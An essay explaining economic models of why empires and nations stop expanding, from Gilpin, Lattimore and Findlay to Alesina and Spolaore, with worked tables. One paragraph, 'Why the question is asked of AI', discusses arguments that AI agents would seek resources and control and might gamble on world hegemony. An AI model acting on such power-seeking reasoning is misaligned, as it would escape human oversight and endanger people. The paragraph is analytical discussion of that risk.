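# Imperial overstretch and the equilibrium size of expanding states

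## Why a state would stop expanding

Theories of imperial overstretch try to explain why states stop growing, and why some that grew very large later weakened. Most compare the costs of expansion with its gains. In a well-known version, the American political scientist Robert Gilpin assumed in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a state tries to change the international system in its favour, through territorial, political and economic expansion, until the marginal cost of further change equals or exceeds the marginal gain.

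The marginal cost of territory is the cost of taking and holding one more province, and the marginal gain is what that province brings in. A state is at its equilibrium size when the two are equal, and it then has no reason to grow or shrink.

Expansion tends to fund further expansion. A conqueror takes land, taxes the people on it, pays for a larger army and conquers again. Before modern industry, when farming yields hardly changed from one century to the next, taking territory was the main way for a state to become richer. If every conquest paid for the next one at the same rate, a single state would eventually rule everyone. As Gilpin points out, that has never happened, so something must make later conquests less profitable than early ones.

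### A worked example

The imaginary figures below describe a state that can annex five provinces one after another, starting with the nearest and richest. All amounts are yearly, and the cost column includes a yearly share of the cost of conquest.

| Province | Yield | Cost of taking and holding | Net gain from this province | Total surplus so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | +70 | 70 |
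| 2 | 80 | 40 | +40 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | +10 | 120 |
| 4 | 45 | 65 | −20 | 100 |
| 5 | 30 | 85 | −55 | 45 |

The third province is only just worth having. The fourth costs 20 more than it yields, so the state does best to stop at three, with a surplus of 120.

A ruler who looks at the whole treasury instead of the latest province will misjudge when to stop expanding. With all five provinces, the state takes in 315 and spends 270, so it is still solvent even though two provinces lose money. Only a sixth province on the same trend, yielding perhaps 20 at a cost of 110, would push the total into deficit. Imperial overstretch means that a state's commitments cost more than its resources can sustain, as they would after the sixth province. Exceeding the equilibrium size is a less serious problem that comes earlier, and a rich state could live with it for a long time.

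The table simplifies costs by showing them rising from the start. Gilpin draws the cost curve as a U. Cost per person falls at first through economies of scale, as more people share the same service, and rises only later. The state therefore grows along an S-shaped path, quickly at first, then more slowly until it stops. He names several forces that slow expansion: natural barriers and distance, rivals who combine against the state, the burden of administration, provinces that would do better on their own, and changes inside the conquering society. He leaves the exact turning point as an empirical question that depends on the technology and circumstances of the time.

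The rule also covers states that annex nothing. A hegemon is a state that dominates an international system without necessarily ruling the others. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) takes its original example, Sparta, from Thucydides, and its modern examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and later the United States. For a hegemon, the next unit of expansion may be an ally to subsidise or a guarantee to honour, and the costs are armed forces, foreign aid and the upkeep of an international economy. The gains are harder to count than those of annexation because other states also benefit from the peace and trade.

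Rulers don't have to draw up such a table for the rule to work. Gilpin borrows the usual defence from economics, that people behave *as if* they had made the calculation. He also writes that, strictly speaking, a state has no interests; only individuals and coalitions of individuals do. The table therefore has to specify whose gains and losses it lists, because a province that loses money for the taxpayers can still greatly benefit the general who governs it.

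### Lattimore's frontier

Owen Lattimore, an American scholar of Inner Asia, had reached much the same idea some forty years before Gilpin by studying the border between China and the steppe. The economist Findlay quotes his definition in *Towards A Model of Territorial Expansion and the Limits of Empire*. According to Lattimore, a major imperial boundary divides regions and peoples but also marks "the optimal limit of growth of one particular society". The limit falls where "centripetal gain" turns into "centrifugal loss", that is, where new land stops adding to the centre's resources and starts to deplete them. Findlay regards this as a verbal statement of the mathematical condition in his own formal model of conquest.

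*Inner Asian Frontiers of China* (Lattimore, 1940) traces the spread of Chinese farming society outward from the great bend of the Yellow River. Returns increased to the east and south but diminished toward the steppe, where running water gave out. By the fourth and third centuries BC, these diminishing returns had become a critical problem. Tribes on that margin, which had until then both farmed and herded, committed themselves to herding on horseback and formed a society that Chinese farming could not absorb. The same civilisation therefore gained by expanding east and south but lost by expanding toward the steppe. The table above does not show this difference because it puts all provinces in a single queue. A state has a margin on each of its frontiers, and its equilibrium size is the area those margins enclose once it has reached all of them.

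Lattimore also describes a frontier that moved because it became cheaper to rule the people beyond it, although the land itself had not changed. The Manchus, who ruled China from 1644 to 1911, controlled the nearer Mongol tribes through subsidies and at first stopped where the good pasture thins out into the Gobi desert. Going further would have required expensive campaigns that new revenue would not have repaid. Within a hundred years, the northern and western Mongols were at war with each other, so the Manchus could intervene at much less cost, and they became overlords of both.

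Rome offers a parallel. The historian C. R. Whittaker, whose work Findlay reports, rejects the old view that the Rhine, the Danube and the Euphrates were natural frontiers, because none of them was impenetrable. He also thinks Roman emperors had some awareness, "however crude", of what economists now call marginal cost. If he is right, Gilpin's "as if" assumption is at least not absurd for the ancient world.

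### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People who write about overstretch often treat three claims as one: that an equilibrium size exists, that states overshoot it, and that overshooting makes them decline. Overshooting presupposes an equilibrium size, but most states may stay within theirs, and a state that exceeds it may bear the burden for generations. The claims are also in some tension, because Gilpin's assumption, read as a description of behaviour, implies that states stop at the equilibrium. If states routinely exceed it, the assumption describes what would be good for them rather than what they do.

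Showing that an equilibrium size exists requires estimates of what the next province would have cost and yielded, based on evidence other than the border itself, such as army payrolls, tax registers and the price of moving grain. The border should then sit roughly where the estimates put it and move when they change. The Manchu case fits this pattern, since the cost of expansion fell and the frontier advanced, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case without figures. Lattimore also already knew that the Manchus had not fought the early campaigns when he judged that those campaigns would have been unprofitable.

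Gilpin himself calls the notion of an optimum size for a given era speculative, and observes that states of greatly varying sizes exist at the same time. This counts against a single best size for all states, but not against the more modest idea that each state has its own stopping point, which depends on its own costs.

The larger danger is circular reasoning. The claim that the Manchus stopped at the Gobi because the cost of going further exceeded the gain needs evidence other than the fact that they stopped. Otherwise every border confirms the rule, including the border of a state that stopped expanding because its king had a riding accident.

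No frontier can contradict Gilpin's theory if analysts can adjust the costs, the gains and the ruler's beliefs after the event, and his framework leaves them much room to do so. He counts security and ideological aims as gains along with revenue, so an analyst can always find some reason why barren land was worth having. He also applies rationality to the attempt rather than the outcome, so a ruinous campaign can count as a sensible decision made on poor information.

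Gilpin presents his ideas as generalisations from history that nobody has yet tested scientifically. He says that they do not predict and that testing them would take another volume. In 1988, he wrote that modern social scientists tend to borrow a standard from physics, under which a meaningful proposition must produce predictions that could turn out false. The marginal rule can meet that standard, but only if someone measures the costs before checking where the state stopped expanding.

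To show that states overshoot, one needs cases in which a state took or kept territory that cost more than it brought in. To blame bad judgement rather than bad luck, one must also show that the loss was foreseeable from the information available at the time. Snyder argues in *Myths of Empire* that overexpansion has been common among the great powers of the industrial age, and that their statesmen exaggerated the benefits of expansion and underrated its costs. He traces this pattern to coalitions of interest groups, each of which wanted its own part of an imperial policy.

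If Snyder is right, a province that cost the country more than it returned may still have been profitable, at least for a while, for the groups that pushed for it. The marginal rule, that a state stops expanding when the next province would cost more than it returns, could then hold for the coalition but not for the nation. Snyder also drew his five cases (Britain, Germany, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union) from the periods when each was most intent on expanding. Such a sample can show how states come to overexpand, but not how often they do. Estimating that would require counting the states that had the chance to expand and declined it, which tend to leave historians less evidence.

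The claim that **overshooting causes decline** is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires comparing states that overshot with similar states that did not, and ruling out other causes. Paul Kennedy's 1987 book on the great powers popularized the term "imperial overstretch" for this danger. Gilpin himself supplies the main rival explanation for decline after great expansion. Once a state has reached equilibrium, he argues, the cost of maintaining its position tends to rise faster than its capacity to pay. The best military techniques become more expensive, and rivals copy them. Private and public consumption take a growing share of national income, which leaves less to invest.

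Suppose the state in the table that correctly stopped at three provinces must now spend 20 more to hold each one. The third province now costs 70 and yields 60, and the total surplus has halved, from 120 to 60. If the cost of each province rises by another 20, the surplus is zero. An observer who arrived at that point would find an empire spending all its revenue on holding its provinces, and might well conclude that it had conquered too much, even though each province was worth taking at the time.

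The remedy would be to give up whatever no longer pays, whether the last provinces were already losing money when the state took them or only began to later. The long time scales make it difficult to tell which happened. Gilpin reckons that the Byzantine and Chinese empires each lasted about a millennium and spent several hundred years of it in decline. Many other causes could have contributed between the last conquest and the end.

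### Why the question is asked of AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that AI agents with very different goals would all seek resources and control, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of both. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant argued that even an AI that cared only about others would find it useful to stay in charge. If that is right, an AI's goals alone may give it no reason to stop acquiring. Expanding states also sought resources for varied aims, and they did stop. They are informative about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at human level or above) only if the causes that stopped them would also act on it. Some of those causes may be human-specific frictions, which are costs of size that arise only because the people giving,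 carrying out or resisting orders are human. Others, such as distance or a well-armed neighbour, might limit anything that tries to expand. Another participant in the discussion gave risk aversion as an example of a limit that may not apply to AI. If the United States had been offered even odds of world hegemony or destruction when it alone had atomic bombs, it would probably have refused, whereas an AI without that aversion to risk might accept.

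## Soldiers, workers and the yield of conquest

The example of the five provinces took the cost of each conquest as given. In Findlay's model of empire, that cost arises because every soldier could have been farming instead.

He imagines a tribe of N people who live at one point on a featureless plain, with hostile tribes all around. Some of them work the land (L) and the rest serve in the army (A), so

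L + A = N.

The workers produce a single crop. Its size, Q(L, T), depends on the number of workers, L, and the territory they farm, T. Doubling both doubles the crop. Adding only workers or only land also increases the crop, but each addition increases it by less than the one before.

The tribe must win and then hold its territory, so the army is a permanent expense. The army controls a circle around the home base, which widens as the army grows. Each extra soldier extends the radius by less than the last one did. Findlay and O'Rourke (2010), in *War, Trade and Natural Resources*, attribute this to longer supply lines and other difficulties of distance. But the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so each extra soldier may still add as much land as the last, or more. Findlay first assumes that each extra soldier adds less land than the last, and later drops the assumption.

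Suppose the tribe wants the largest possible crop. Moving one more person from the fields to the army loses the food that person would have grown. It gains a strip of land, on which the remaining farmers can grow something. The crop is largest when the loss equals the gain:

∂Q/∂L = (∂Q/∂T) × (dT/dA).

The left side is a worker's marginal product, meaning the extra crop from one more worker. The right side is a soldier's marginal product, meaning the land he adds multiplied by the extra crop from one more unit of land. The two sides are therefore the food lost and the food gained when one more worker becomes a soldier. The equilibrium size is the land the army holds when the two are equal.

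The condition does not require the soldiers to be human. Findlay notes its strong formal resemblance to biologists' models of how ant colonies divide into soldiers and workers. Any society that must split a limited stock of labour between producing and fighting faces the same trade-off, although it would take a different form for a state that could manufacture soldiers or workers.

### A worked example

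The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Findlay. Let Q = L^(1−a) × T^a and T = k × A^b, with a and b between 0 and 1. Here a measures how much land matters to the crop, b measures how quickly territory grows with the army, and k measures how effective the army is against its neighbours.

With these formulas, a worker's marginal product is (1−a)Q/L and a soldier's is abQ/A. Setting them equal gives the best share of the tribe to put under arms:

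A/N = ab / (1 − a + ab).

If a and b are both 0.5, the share is one third. The table shows a tribe of 1,200 people with k = 40.

| Soldiers | Workers | Territory | Crop | Added by one more worker | Added by one more soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 400 | 663 | 0.30 | 1.66 |
| 225 | 975 | 600 | 765 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 625 | 575 | 1,000 | 758 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
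| 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 600 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The best army has 400 soldiers. (A third of the population is an unrealistic share that comes from the round numbers. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 it would be 8%.)

An army of 625 holds a quarter more land than an army of 400, and the crop is only 5% smaller, so a ruler who valued land for its own sake might prefer the larger army. Findlay and O'Rourke suggest a better warning sign, the army's pay as a share of output. If each soldier must earn what a worker would add, the army of 400 costs 200, or a quarter of the crop. The army of 625 costs 412, more than half the crop, because there are more soldiers and because scarce farmers have driven up the wage. Rent on land is always half the crop in this example, so a tax on rents could pay for the smaller army twice over, but even a tax that took all the rent couldn't pay for the larger one.

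In Findlay and O'Rourke's interpretation, imperial overstretch begins when a leader such as Alexander or Napoleon expands the army past its best size for the sake of glory. Output falls, the tax burden rises, and the state has less to spare when someone attacks it or a province revolts. Findlay's example is the Habsburgs, who spent the riches of their overseas possessions on holding Flanders and their other European inheritances as a point of honour. The model makes the fiscal danger clear but does not predict when the state will collapse.

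Now suppose better weapons double k to 80. The army of 400 holds 1,600 units of land instead of 800, and the crop rises by 41%, to 1,131. The best army is still 400. Each soldier wins more land, but the extra land also makes farmers more productive, so more of the crop is lost when one leaves the fields. With these formulas, the two effects cancel exactly. Where land and labour are poor substitutes, better weapons make farmers so much scarcer relative to land that the best army shrinks. Findlay finds that better farming methods also have an ambiguous effect on army size, because they make land more valuable but increase the crop lost when a man leaves the fields.

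An army's effectiveness also depends on its enemies. The steppe nomads acquired iron weapons through contact with China, which made it harder for China to hold the same territory. The Chinese in turn depended on the nomads for horses and for training in how to ride them. On the Roman frontier, Germanic tribes learned from the empire while serving as mercenaries in its army. A frontier could therefore move back and forth even if no one's ambitions changed.

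The model also helps explain why nomads founded so many empires. Herders on poor land have little to lose by going to war, and riding and hunting already train them for it. Sociologists had treated the share of a population under arms as a given trait of each society, but Findlay derives it from resources and technology.

### Conquering people as well as land

In the model so far, the tribe kills or expels everyone it conquers. Most empires kept the inhabitants because they could work, fight or pay tax. Findlay therefore lets the population grow with the territory, so the constraint becomes L + A = N[T(A)]. A soldier now wins both land and the labour of the people on it.

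If every eight units of conquered land in the worked example come with five people who join the tribe on equal terms, the best army size rises from 400 to 900, the territory to 1,200 and the population to 1,950. The crop is about 1,122. If the conquered land had been empty, an army of 900 would have reduced the tribe's food by a quarter.

Findlay and O'Rourke prove that an inclusive empire of this kind is larger, other things being equal, than one that takes only land. Its size is still limited, because each additional soldier wins less land, and so fewer people, than the one before. They cite many historians' view that Rome grew large and lasted because it gave citizenship to its subjects, while the Greek city-states restricted citizenship and never held a wide territory for long.

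The Roman figures suggest that conquest brought people as well as land, though not in a fixed proportion. By one historian's estimates, Roman territory grew almost fivefold, from 5,500 square kilometres in 338 BC to over 26,000 in 264 BC, while the free population rose from about 350,000 to 900,000. Another historian puts the population in 338 BC at a million or more, so the estimates are too uncertain to support very precise conclusions.

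In the example, output per person falls from 0.67 to 0.58 when the tribe absorbs its neighbours, so the founders gain only if they take part of what the newcomers grow. An empire that shares everything equally therefore has less reason to expand than its total output suggests. Many empires did not share equally. The Spartans left all productive work to their serfs, the helots, and spent their own time on war and on supervising the helots. Findlay assumes complete assimilation, and so leaves out both supervision and the troops needed to hold down people who do not want to belong.

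### When a small state could be stable at a large size

If the radius grows fast enough at first, each additional soldier wins more land than the last, and diminishing returns set in only later. Findlay shows that the curves for a soldier's gain and cost can then cross at three army sizes.

A tribe at the small size has no reason to add a few soldiers, since they would cost more than they brought in. This remains true up to the middling size, so an army that drifted into that range would shrink back. Between the middling and the large size, an added soldier brings in more than he costs. A tribe can stay at the small size indefinitely if its leaders consider only small increases or can't raise enough men to pass the middling size.

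The jump to empire takes something unusual, and Findlay gives three cases. The Arab tribes ended their feuds and came together under Islam, and within a generation they had conquered most of the land from Spain to India. The Mongols were a loose confederacy that lived off its richer neighbours until Genghis Khan united them into a centralised kingdom. They numbered about one million at the start of the thirteenth century, and by 1260 their empire contained about 100 million people. In southern Africa in the early nineteenth century, the Zulu chief Shaka combined military innovations with terror against rival chieftains.

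All three conquests proved difficult to sustain, which Findlay takes as a sign of how hard they were to establish. But the large size is stable in his diagram, so an empire that has reached it should be hard to dislodge. He could explain the difficulty with an idea from the Arab historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought that conquering groups succeed because of a solidarity that fades once they have won. If solidarity fades, the same number of soldiers holds less land, and the large equilibrium may disappear. But this explanation depends on how long solidarity lasts, which the model doesn't determine.

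The marginal rule is also harder to test when there are two equilibria. A border may lie where the next province would yield less than it costs, even though the next twenty together would yield more than they cost. Good estimates of the cost and yield of one more province would correctly predict that the state stops there, but would not show that it could expand rapidly under a different leader.

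### Two empires and one frontier

The hostile tribes in the basic model have no strategy. To add an opponent that does, Findlay makes the world a disc of radius 1, where one empire, the Heartland, holds an inner circle and its rival, the Rimland, holds the ring around it. The frontier's distance from the centre depends on the sizes of the two armies. A frontier at half the radius gives the Heartland only a quarter of the area, and the frontier must be at about 71% of the radius for the Heartland to hold half the area.

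Each empire chooses the best army size for itself given the size of the other's army. Economists call the schedule of these choices a reaction function. The frontier settles where the two functions cross, because neither empire can then gain by changing its army alone. Under the marginal rule, each empire has stopped where one more soldier costs as much as he wins, and that cost depends partly on the rival's army.

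The balance depends on more than which side has the better army. Findlay applies the model to China, a Heartland rich in industry that had little need for more land. It faced nomads who had good reason to hold a great deal of land. The nomads could have most of the territory while China had most of the wealth. In Europe he sees the reverse, with land-based kingdoms such as Prussia and Austria-Hungary at the centre and trading nations such as Portugal, Holland and England around the edge.

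Both reaction functions slope downward, so each empire fields fewer soldiers when its rival fields more, because conquest has become less rewarding. This is the opposite of an arms race, in which each side arms further when the other does. Findlay assumes the relative slopes that make the frontier stable rather than deriving them. The two-empire model therefore shows that the ordinary costs and gains of conquest can lead rivals to halt each other's expansion, but not that they usually do.

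### Paying, threatening or attacking

The tribe in Findlay's model can gain land only with its army. A conqueror can also pay a country's rulers to join, or frighten them into surrender. Economists have modelled the choice among these methods, with Rome as the main example.

Suppose ruling a country is worth 100 to its present rulers and 100 × v to Rome, where v is above 1 if Rome would govern it better, widen its trade or gain a useful military position. Let e be the effectiveness of money spent on legions compared with money spent on defence.

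If Rome pays the rulers 100 to join, it gains 100(v − 1), so paying is worthwhile only when v is above 1. Rome can instead threaten them with a force costing 100/e, which is strong enough that they would rather surrender than pay for a defence. It can also attack with a smaller force, in which case the defenders fight back and Rome wins with probability ev/2, for an expected gain of 100 × ev²/4. Attacking makes sense only when ev is below 2, because above that Rome does best to send enough troops to make the rulers surrender.

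| Country | v | e | Gain from paying | Gain from threatening | Expected gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to Rome, well defended | 1.5 | 0.5 | **50** | −50 | 28 |
| Useful to Rome, easily beaten | 1.5 | 2 | 50 | **100** | not applicable |
| Worth less to Rome than to its rulers | 0.8 | 1 | −20 | −20 | **16** |

Attacking the last country is a gamble. Rome spends 16 for a 40% chance of a prize worth 80.

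In this form the model predicts that Rome would want every country in the world, because sending some small force always has a positive expected gain. The model produces a limit only if sending any force at all has a fixed cost. With a fixed cost of 20, the country in the last row is no longer worth attacking. An empire stops expanding when the remaining countries are too poor to cover that cost or too well defended, and are not valuable enough to buy. Scotland, which was poor and hard to settle, fits this description. This limit differs from Findlay's because holding ten provinces does not make the eleventh more expensive.

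The model fits many historical cases, perhaps too easily. Rome mostly subsidised client kings on its northern and eastern borders, where its legions had mixed success and allies were useful. It fought for Dacia, a richer and more advanced country with less to gain from annexation. In 1938 and 1939 Germany threatened Austria and Czechoslovakia into submission, and then had to attack Poland. But nobody has measured v or e independently of what the conquerors did. Early Rome also fought neighbours it should have been able to intimidate. The explanation offered is that it could not yet afford a large enough army. That is plausible, since its soldiers were part-timers, but a shortage of money could also explain away many other cases.

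### Whether industry made conquest unprofitable

Findlay later adds a second sector to his model, manufacturing, which uses workers and capital but no land. People now work in farming, manufacturing or the army. If the price of manufactured goods rises, or capital accumulates, manufacturing draws workers out of farming. Soldiers then cost more, and the land they win is worth less because there are fewer people to farm it. The state does best to shrink its army and give up some territory. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, the earlier formula implies that if the importance of land, a, falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the best army size falls from a third of the population to a ninth.

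He allows two exceptions. If workers are scarce at home and plentiful abroad, industry makes it more attractive to capture people. Burmese kings had fought Thailand from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century to carry off its population, especially skilled craftsmen. The second and larger exception arises because workshops also make weapons. Industrial progress then raises both the cost of a soldier and the amount of territory he can take, and conquest may become more profitable, particularly while only one side has the new weapons.

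*Crude Calculations* (2021) uses this tension to explain why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth would be easy to extract. Higher productivity raises the value of the resources a country diverts to conquest, but it also reduces the amount a conquest requires. If a campaign needs 100,000 people, each of whom would produce 10 units at home, the country gives up one million units of output. If civilian productivity doubles, it gives up two million. If military productivity also doubles, the campaign needs only 50,000 people and the loss returns to one million. The outcome depends on where a country directs its innovation, and since at least 1950 most of the investment has gone into civilian technology. Conquest may therefore have become a poor use of resources for the most productive countries, even where the prize, such as an oil field, was as large as ever.

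A broader theory of imperialism and decolonisation adds two factors to rising labour costs. New technology gives an expanding power a temporary advantage, and economic development reduces the gains from seizing land, minerals and capital.

The nineteenth century seems not to fit this pattern, because the most industrial countries were then building the largest empires. *Rise and Fall of Empires in the Industrial Era* (Bonfatti and Coşar, 2024) compares the growth of 13 empires between 1830 and 1913 with their industrial output per person in 1913, and finds a correlation of 0.59. It measures an empire's size by the number of present-day countries inside it. Britain, France, Germany, Belgium, Italy, Japan and Russia expanded, while less industrial empires such as the Spanish, Portuguese and Ottoman stagnated or shrank.

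In Findlay's model, manufactures sell at a fixed price, so the empire never has to look for customers. Bonfatti and Coşar instead explain an empire's size by trade. They treat an empire as a way to make trade cheaper between one industrial country and its agricultural colonies, through shared laws, language and administration. The coloniser gains the tax it can collect from each new colony. A colony will tolerate a tax as long as it is no worse off than it would be after a revolt, so the highest tax it will accept depends on how much it gains from cheaper trade and how much damage a revolt would do. The empire stops growing when the tax from the last colony just covers the cost of governing it.

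In Bonfatti and Coşar's model, the spread of industry first spreads empires across the world and then breaks them up. When only one country makes industrial goods, a colony buys all its manufactures there, and belonging to the empire makes all of them cheaper. When ten countries make them, the empire lowers the price of only one country's products, so the colony would lose little by leaving. With the model's parameter values, the maximum tax on a colony that could revolt without any damage is about 2.7% of income with one industrial country and 0.9% with ten. The effect is stronger when products are more varied, because industrial countries then trade more with one another.

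The 1950s fit this pattern well. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, commissioned a cost-benefit analysis of the empire in 1957, as British trade was shifting toward Europe. By 1959 Malaya was buying half its imported iron and steel from Japan. Most French industries had come to favour decolonisation, but cotton textile firms that depended on colonial markets opposed it. Earlier, even colonies with little trade could be worth keeping if they cost little. By one estimate, French spending on the colonisation of West Africa was 0.29% of French public expenditure from 1844 to 1957.

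However, the correlation is weaker support for the trade mechanism. It rests on 13 empires, and industrial countries also had better guns, steamships and tax systems, any of which could have lowered the cost of conquest instead of raising the gain. Whichever of these mattered most, the rise of industrial empires counts against the simple claim that industry makes conquest unprofitable.

Colonies were mostly agricultural. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined whether industrial societies are worth conquering, using the German occupations in both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless conqueror can make such societies pay by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate, even though output may depend on skilled people who can refuse to cooperate or quietly do their jobs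 badly. Development may even help the occupier, because a modern economy provides more means of coercion and gives its people stronger motives to cooperate. He conservatively estimates that a conquered country is worth half as much to its conqueror as a committed ally of the same size.

He also found conditions under which conquest did not pay. Some occupiers lacked the will to exploit the territory or put strategic aims ahead of revenue. Some territories were too poor, and others needed longer to develop than the occupier was willing to wait. In *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of the book, the international relations scholar Danchev finds its self-assurance disquieting and asks whether conquest pays in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. The question is fair, but these places have little in common with the industrial economies Liberman studied, so they limit the scope of his finding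 more than they refute it.

A more serious difficulty is that an occupation can be profitable even when the war as a whole is not. Germany extracted a great deal from occupied Western Europe but lost everything it had taken, because its conquests had helped to unite the countries that defeated it. The value of a territory once held therefore covers only the gains in the marginal rule, not the losses that conquest can bring.

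Liberman's evidence is therefore compatible with the argument from productivity. An occupier may extract plenty from an industrial society even if the soldiers and equipment needed to take it would produce more at home. But the belief that modern economies are worthless to anyone who seizes them by force seems wrong. Liberman thinks wars of expansion become more likely when countries close their markets, because a state that can't buy what it needs from abroad gives up less trade by going to war for it.

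## Shared public goods, differing preferences and the size of nations

Findlay's tribe expands until the food lost by adding one more soldier equals the food he wins. The American economist David Friedman started from taxes instead. In *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (1977), he assumed that each territory goes to the ruler who can raise the most revenue from it, since that ruler will pay the most to have it. Borders then settle where they maximize the rulers' combined revenue, net of collection costs.

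The size of a state therefore depends on what it taxes. According to Friedman's abstract, which the blog Isegoria quotes, taxes on trade should produce large nations and taxes on land rent small ones. Trade favours size because rulers who divide a trade route collect less from it than a single ruler would. Suppose merchants would carry 12 loads a day on a free road, and one load fewer for every coin of toll per load. A ruler who owns the whole road does best to charge 6 coins, which brings in 36 a day. If two rulers own half the road each, each does best to charge 4, because neither counts the traffic that the other loses to his toll. Merchants then pay 8 coins a load and carry 4 loads, so the two rulers collect only 32 between them. With three owners the total falls to 27. Since a single owner would collect more than several do together, he could afford to buy the others out.

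Land can't move, so dividing it among several rulers doesn't drive away tax revenue. A state that relies on taxing workers, who can leave, should close its borders or have a homogeneous culture. Thousand Nations' *Secession Week 2010 The Size of Nations* (2010), a blog post on the theory, explains that leaving a large country with a single culture is harder because the alternatives are further away, both physically and culturally.

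Friedman thought this pattern fitted European history from Roman times onward, though he had only preliminary numerical tests. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, compares the theory to the Coase theorem, the idea that property ends up with whoever values it most if owners can bargain freely. In the theory, the resulting borders are efficient for the rulers, and subjects matter only as a source of revenue. Their opinion of the government affects its size only if they leave.

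### Citizens on a line

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), modeled the trade-off between economies of scale in government and the disadvantages of ruling people who want different things from it.

Courts, defence and a currency are public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. This creates the economies of scale, but it also means that everyone in the country has to share the same ones. Spolaore observes that people who like turkey sandwiches and people who like chicken can each buy what they want, but they can't each have their own foreign policy or legal system. Heterogeneity cost is the loss people suffer when one government must serve differing preferences, and it tends to rise as a state takes in more varied regions.

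The model places the world's population evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A person's position stands for both where he lives and what kind of government he wants. Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, writes the welfare of a citizen as

U = g(1 − a·l) + y − t.

Here g is the value of a government that suits the citizen perfectly, l is his distance from the actual government, and a measures how quickly its value falls with distance. His income is y and his tax is t. Every government costs the same fixed amount, k, so each citizen of a nation that covers a share s of the line pays k/s.

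A government that sits in the middle of its nation is at most s/2 away from any citizen, and s/4 away on average. The average cost per citizen is therefore

k/s + ga·s/4.

Enlarging the nation slightly saves each citizen k/s² in tax per unit of added size and costs the average citizen ga/4 in extra distance. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the efficient size:

s = 2√(k/ga).

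The efficient nation is larger when government costs more and smaller when preferences are stronger or more varied. If k/ga is 1/64, as in the table (k = 1, ga = 64), the efficient size is a quarter of the line, so the efficient number of nations is four.

| Nations | Tax per person | Average loss from distance | Average total cost | Total cost for a citizen at the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 33 |
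| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | **8** | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

The efficient number of nations is four. A single world state would cost more than twice as much, but three or five nations would cost only 2 to 4% more.

### What voters and rulers would choose

Suppose the four nations vote on whether to redraw the map as five equal ones. Everyone's tax would rise by 1, but about 54% of the people in each nation would gain more than that from being closer to a capital, so the proposal would pass everywhere. The others would lose more in total than the majority gained, raising the average cost from 8 to 8.2. Supporters of the change don't count the cost to people who were already near their old capital.

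The voters stop dividing nations when the borders would no longer hold. If a nation grows by a small amount, its capital moves half that amount further from the citizens at its new edge. They lose ga/2 per unit of growth and save k/s² in tax. If the tax saving is larger, people just across the border want to join as well, and the nation keeps growing at its neighbour's expense. Borders are therefore stable only when s is at least

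√(2k/ga).

This agrees with Radax, who gives the number of nations under voting as √(ga/2k). The voted size is about 29% smaller than the efficient size, whatever the values of k, g and a. In the example, the voted size is 0.18 of the line, which gives 5.7 nations. The number of nations must be whole, and six would have unstable borders, so the outcome is five.

Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, give the size that rulers would choose if they cared only about their own income. A ruler takes as much tax as he can but must keep a share δ of his subjects above some minimum level of welfare, or they will overthrow him. It is cheapest to satisfy those nearest the capital. The furthest of them lives at a distance of δs/2, and the highest tax he will bear sets the tax for everyone. Leaving trade aside, the resulting size is

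√(2k/(δ·ga)).

The paper describes each ruler as maximising his own total income, but the formula follows only if the rulers divide the line to maximise their combined income, as Friedman assumed.

When δ is one half, rulers choose the efficient size, a quarter of the line. A ruler who needs to satisfy only one subject in eight chooses half the line, and one who needs to satisfy only one in thirty-two chooses all of it. The less a ruler depends on his subjects, the more heterogeneity cost he can impose on them, so dictators form countries larger than the efficient size and democratisation breaks them up. Spolaore contrasts the Ottoman government, which could tolerate very different minorities across its empire, with the smaller and more democratic states of the past two centuries, which often tried to make their citizens alike through schooling or by force.

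If δ is 1, meaning the ruler must keep everyone content, the ruler's formula becomes the same as the voters'. Friedman makes this point in a review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book, *The Size of Nations*, for the Independent Institute. A dictator might have to keep every subject content enough not to assassinate him, and his country would then be just as inefficiently small as a democracy. The prediction that dictators rule larger countries therefore depends on whether they can safely neglect most of their subjects.

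### Why compensation rarely keeps a country together

If a break-up costs the losers more than it gives the winners, the losers could pay the winners to stay. Spolaore shows how this would work with three regions of equal population, North, Centre and South. Suppose each citizen's share of the fixed cost of government is 90 if the regions are independent and 30 in a union. The union has the kind of government the Centre wants, so each northerner and southerner bears a heterogeneity cost of 75.

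The outer regions would leave, because a saving of 60 doesn't make up for a loss of 75. Each of their citizens would gain 15, but each citizen of the Centre would lose 60. If each citizen of the Centre instead paid 50, split equally between one northerner and one southerner, everyone would be 10 better off in the union than alone. In general, the outer regions leave when the heterogeneity cost exceeds two thirds of the fixed cost per person, although the union is worth keeping until the heterogeneity cost exceeds the full fixed cost per person.

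Such payments are rare. Officials can't easily measure how much people dislike belonging to a country, and the taxes needed for the payments discourage work and saving. The central government may also stop paying once secession has become difficult. Italy dealt with this problem in the German-speaking province of South Tyrol (Bolzano) after separatist violence in the 1960s. It signed a treaty with Austria in 1971 that gave the province more autonomy and allowed disputes to go to the International Court of Justice. Friedman suggests that the Canadian government's concessions to Quebec are another example of a country paying a region to stay.

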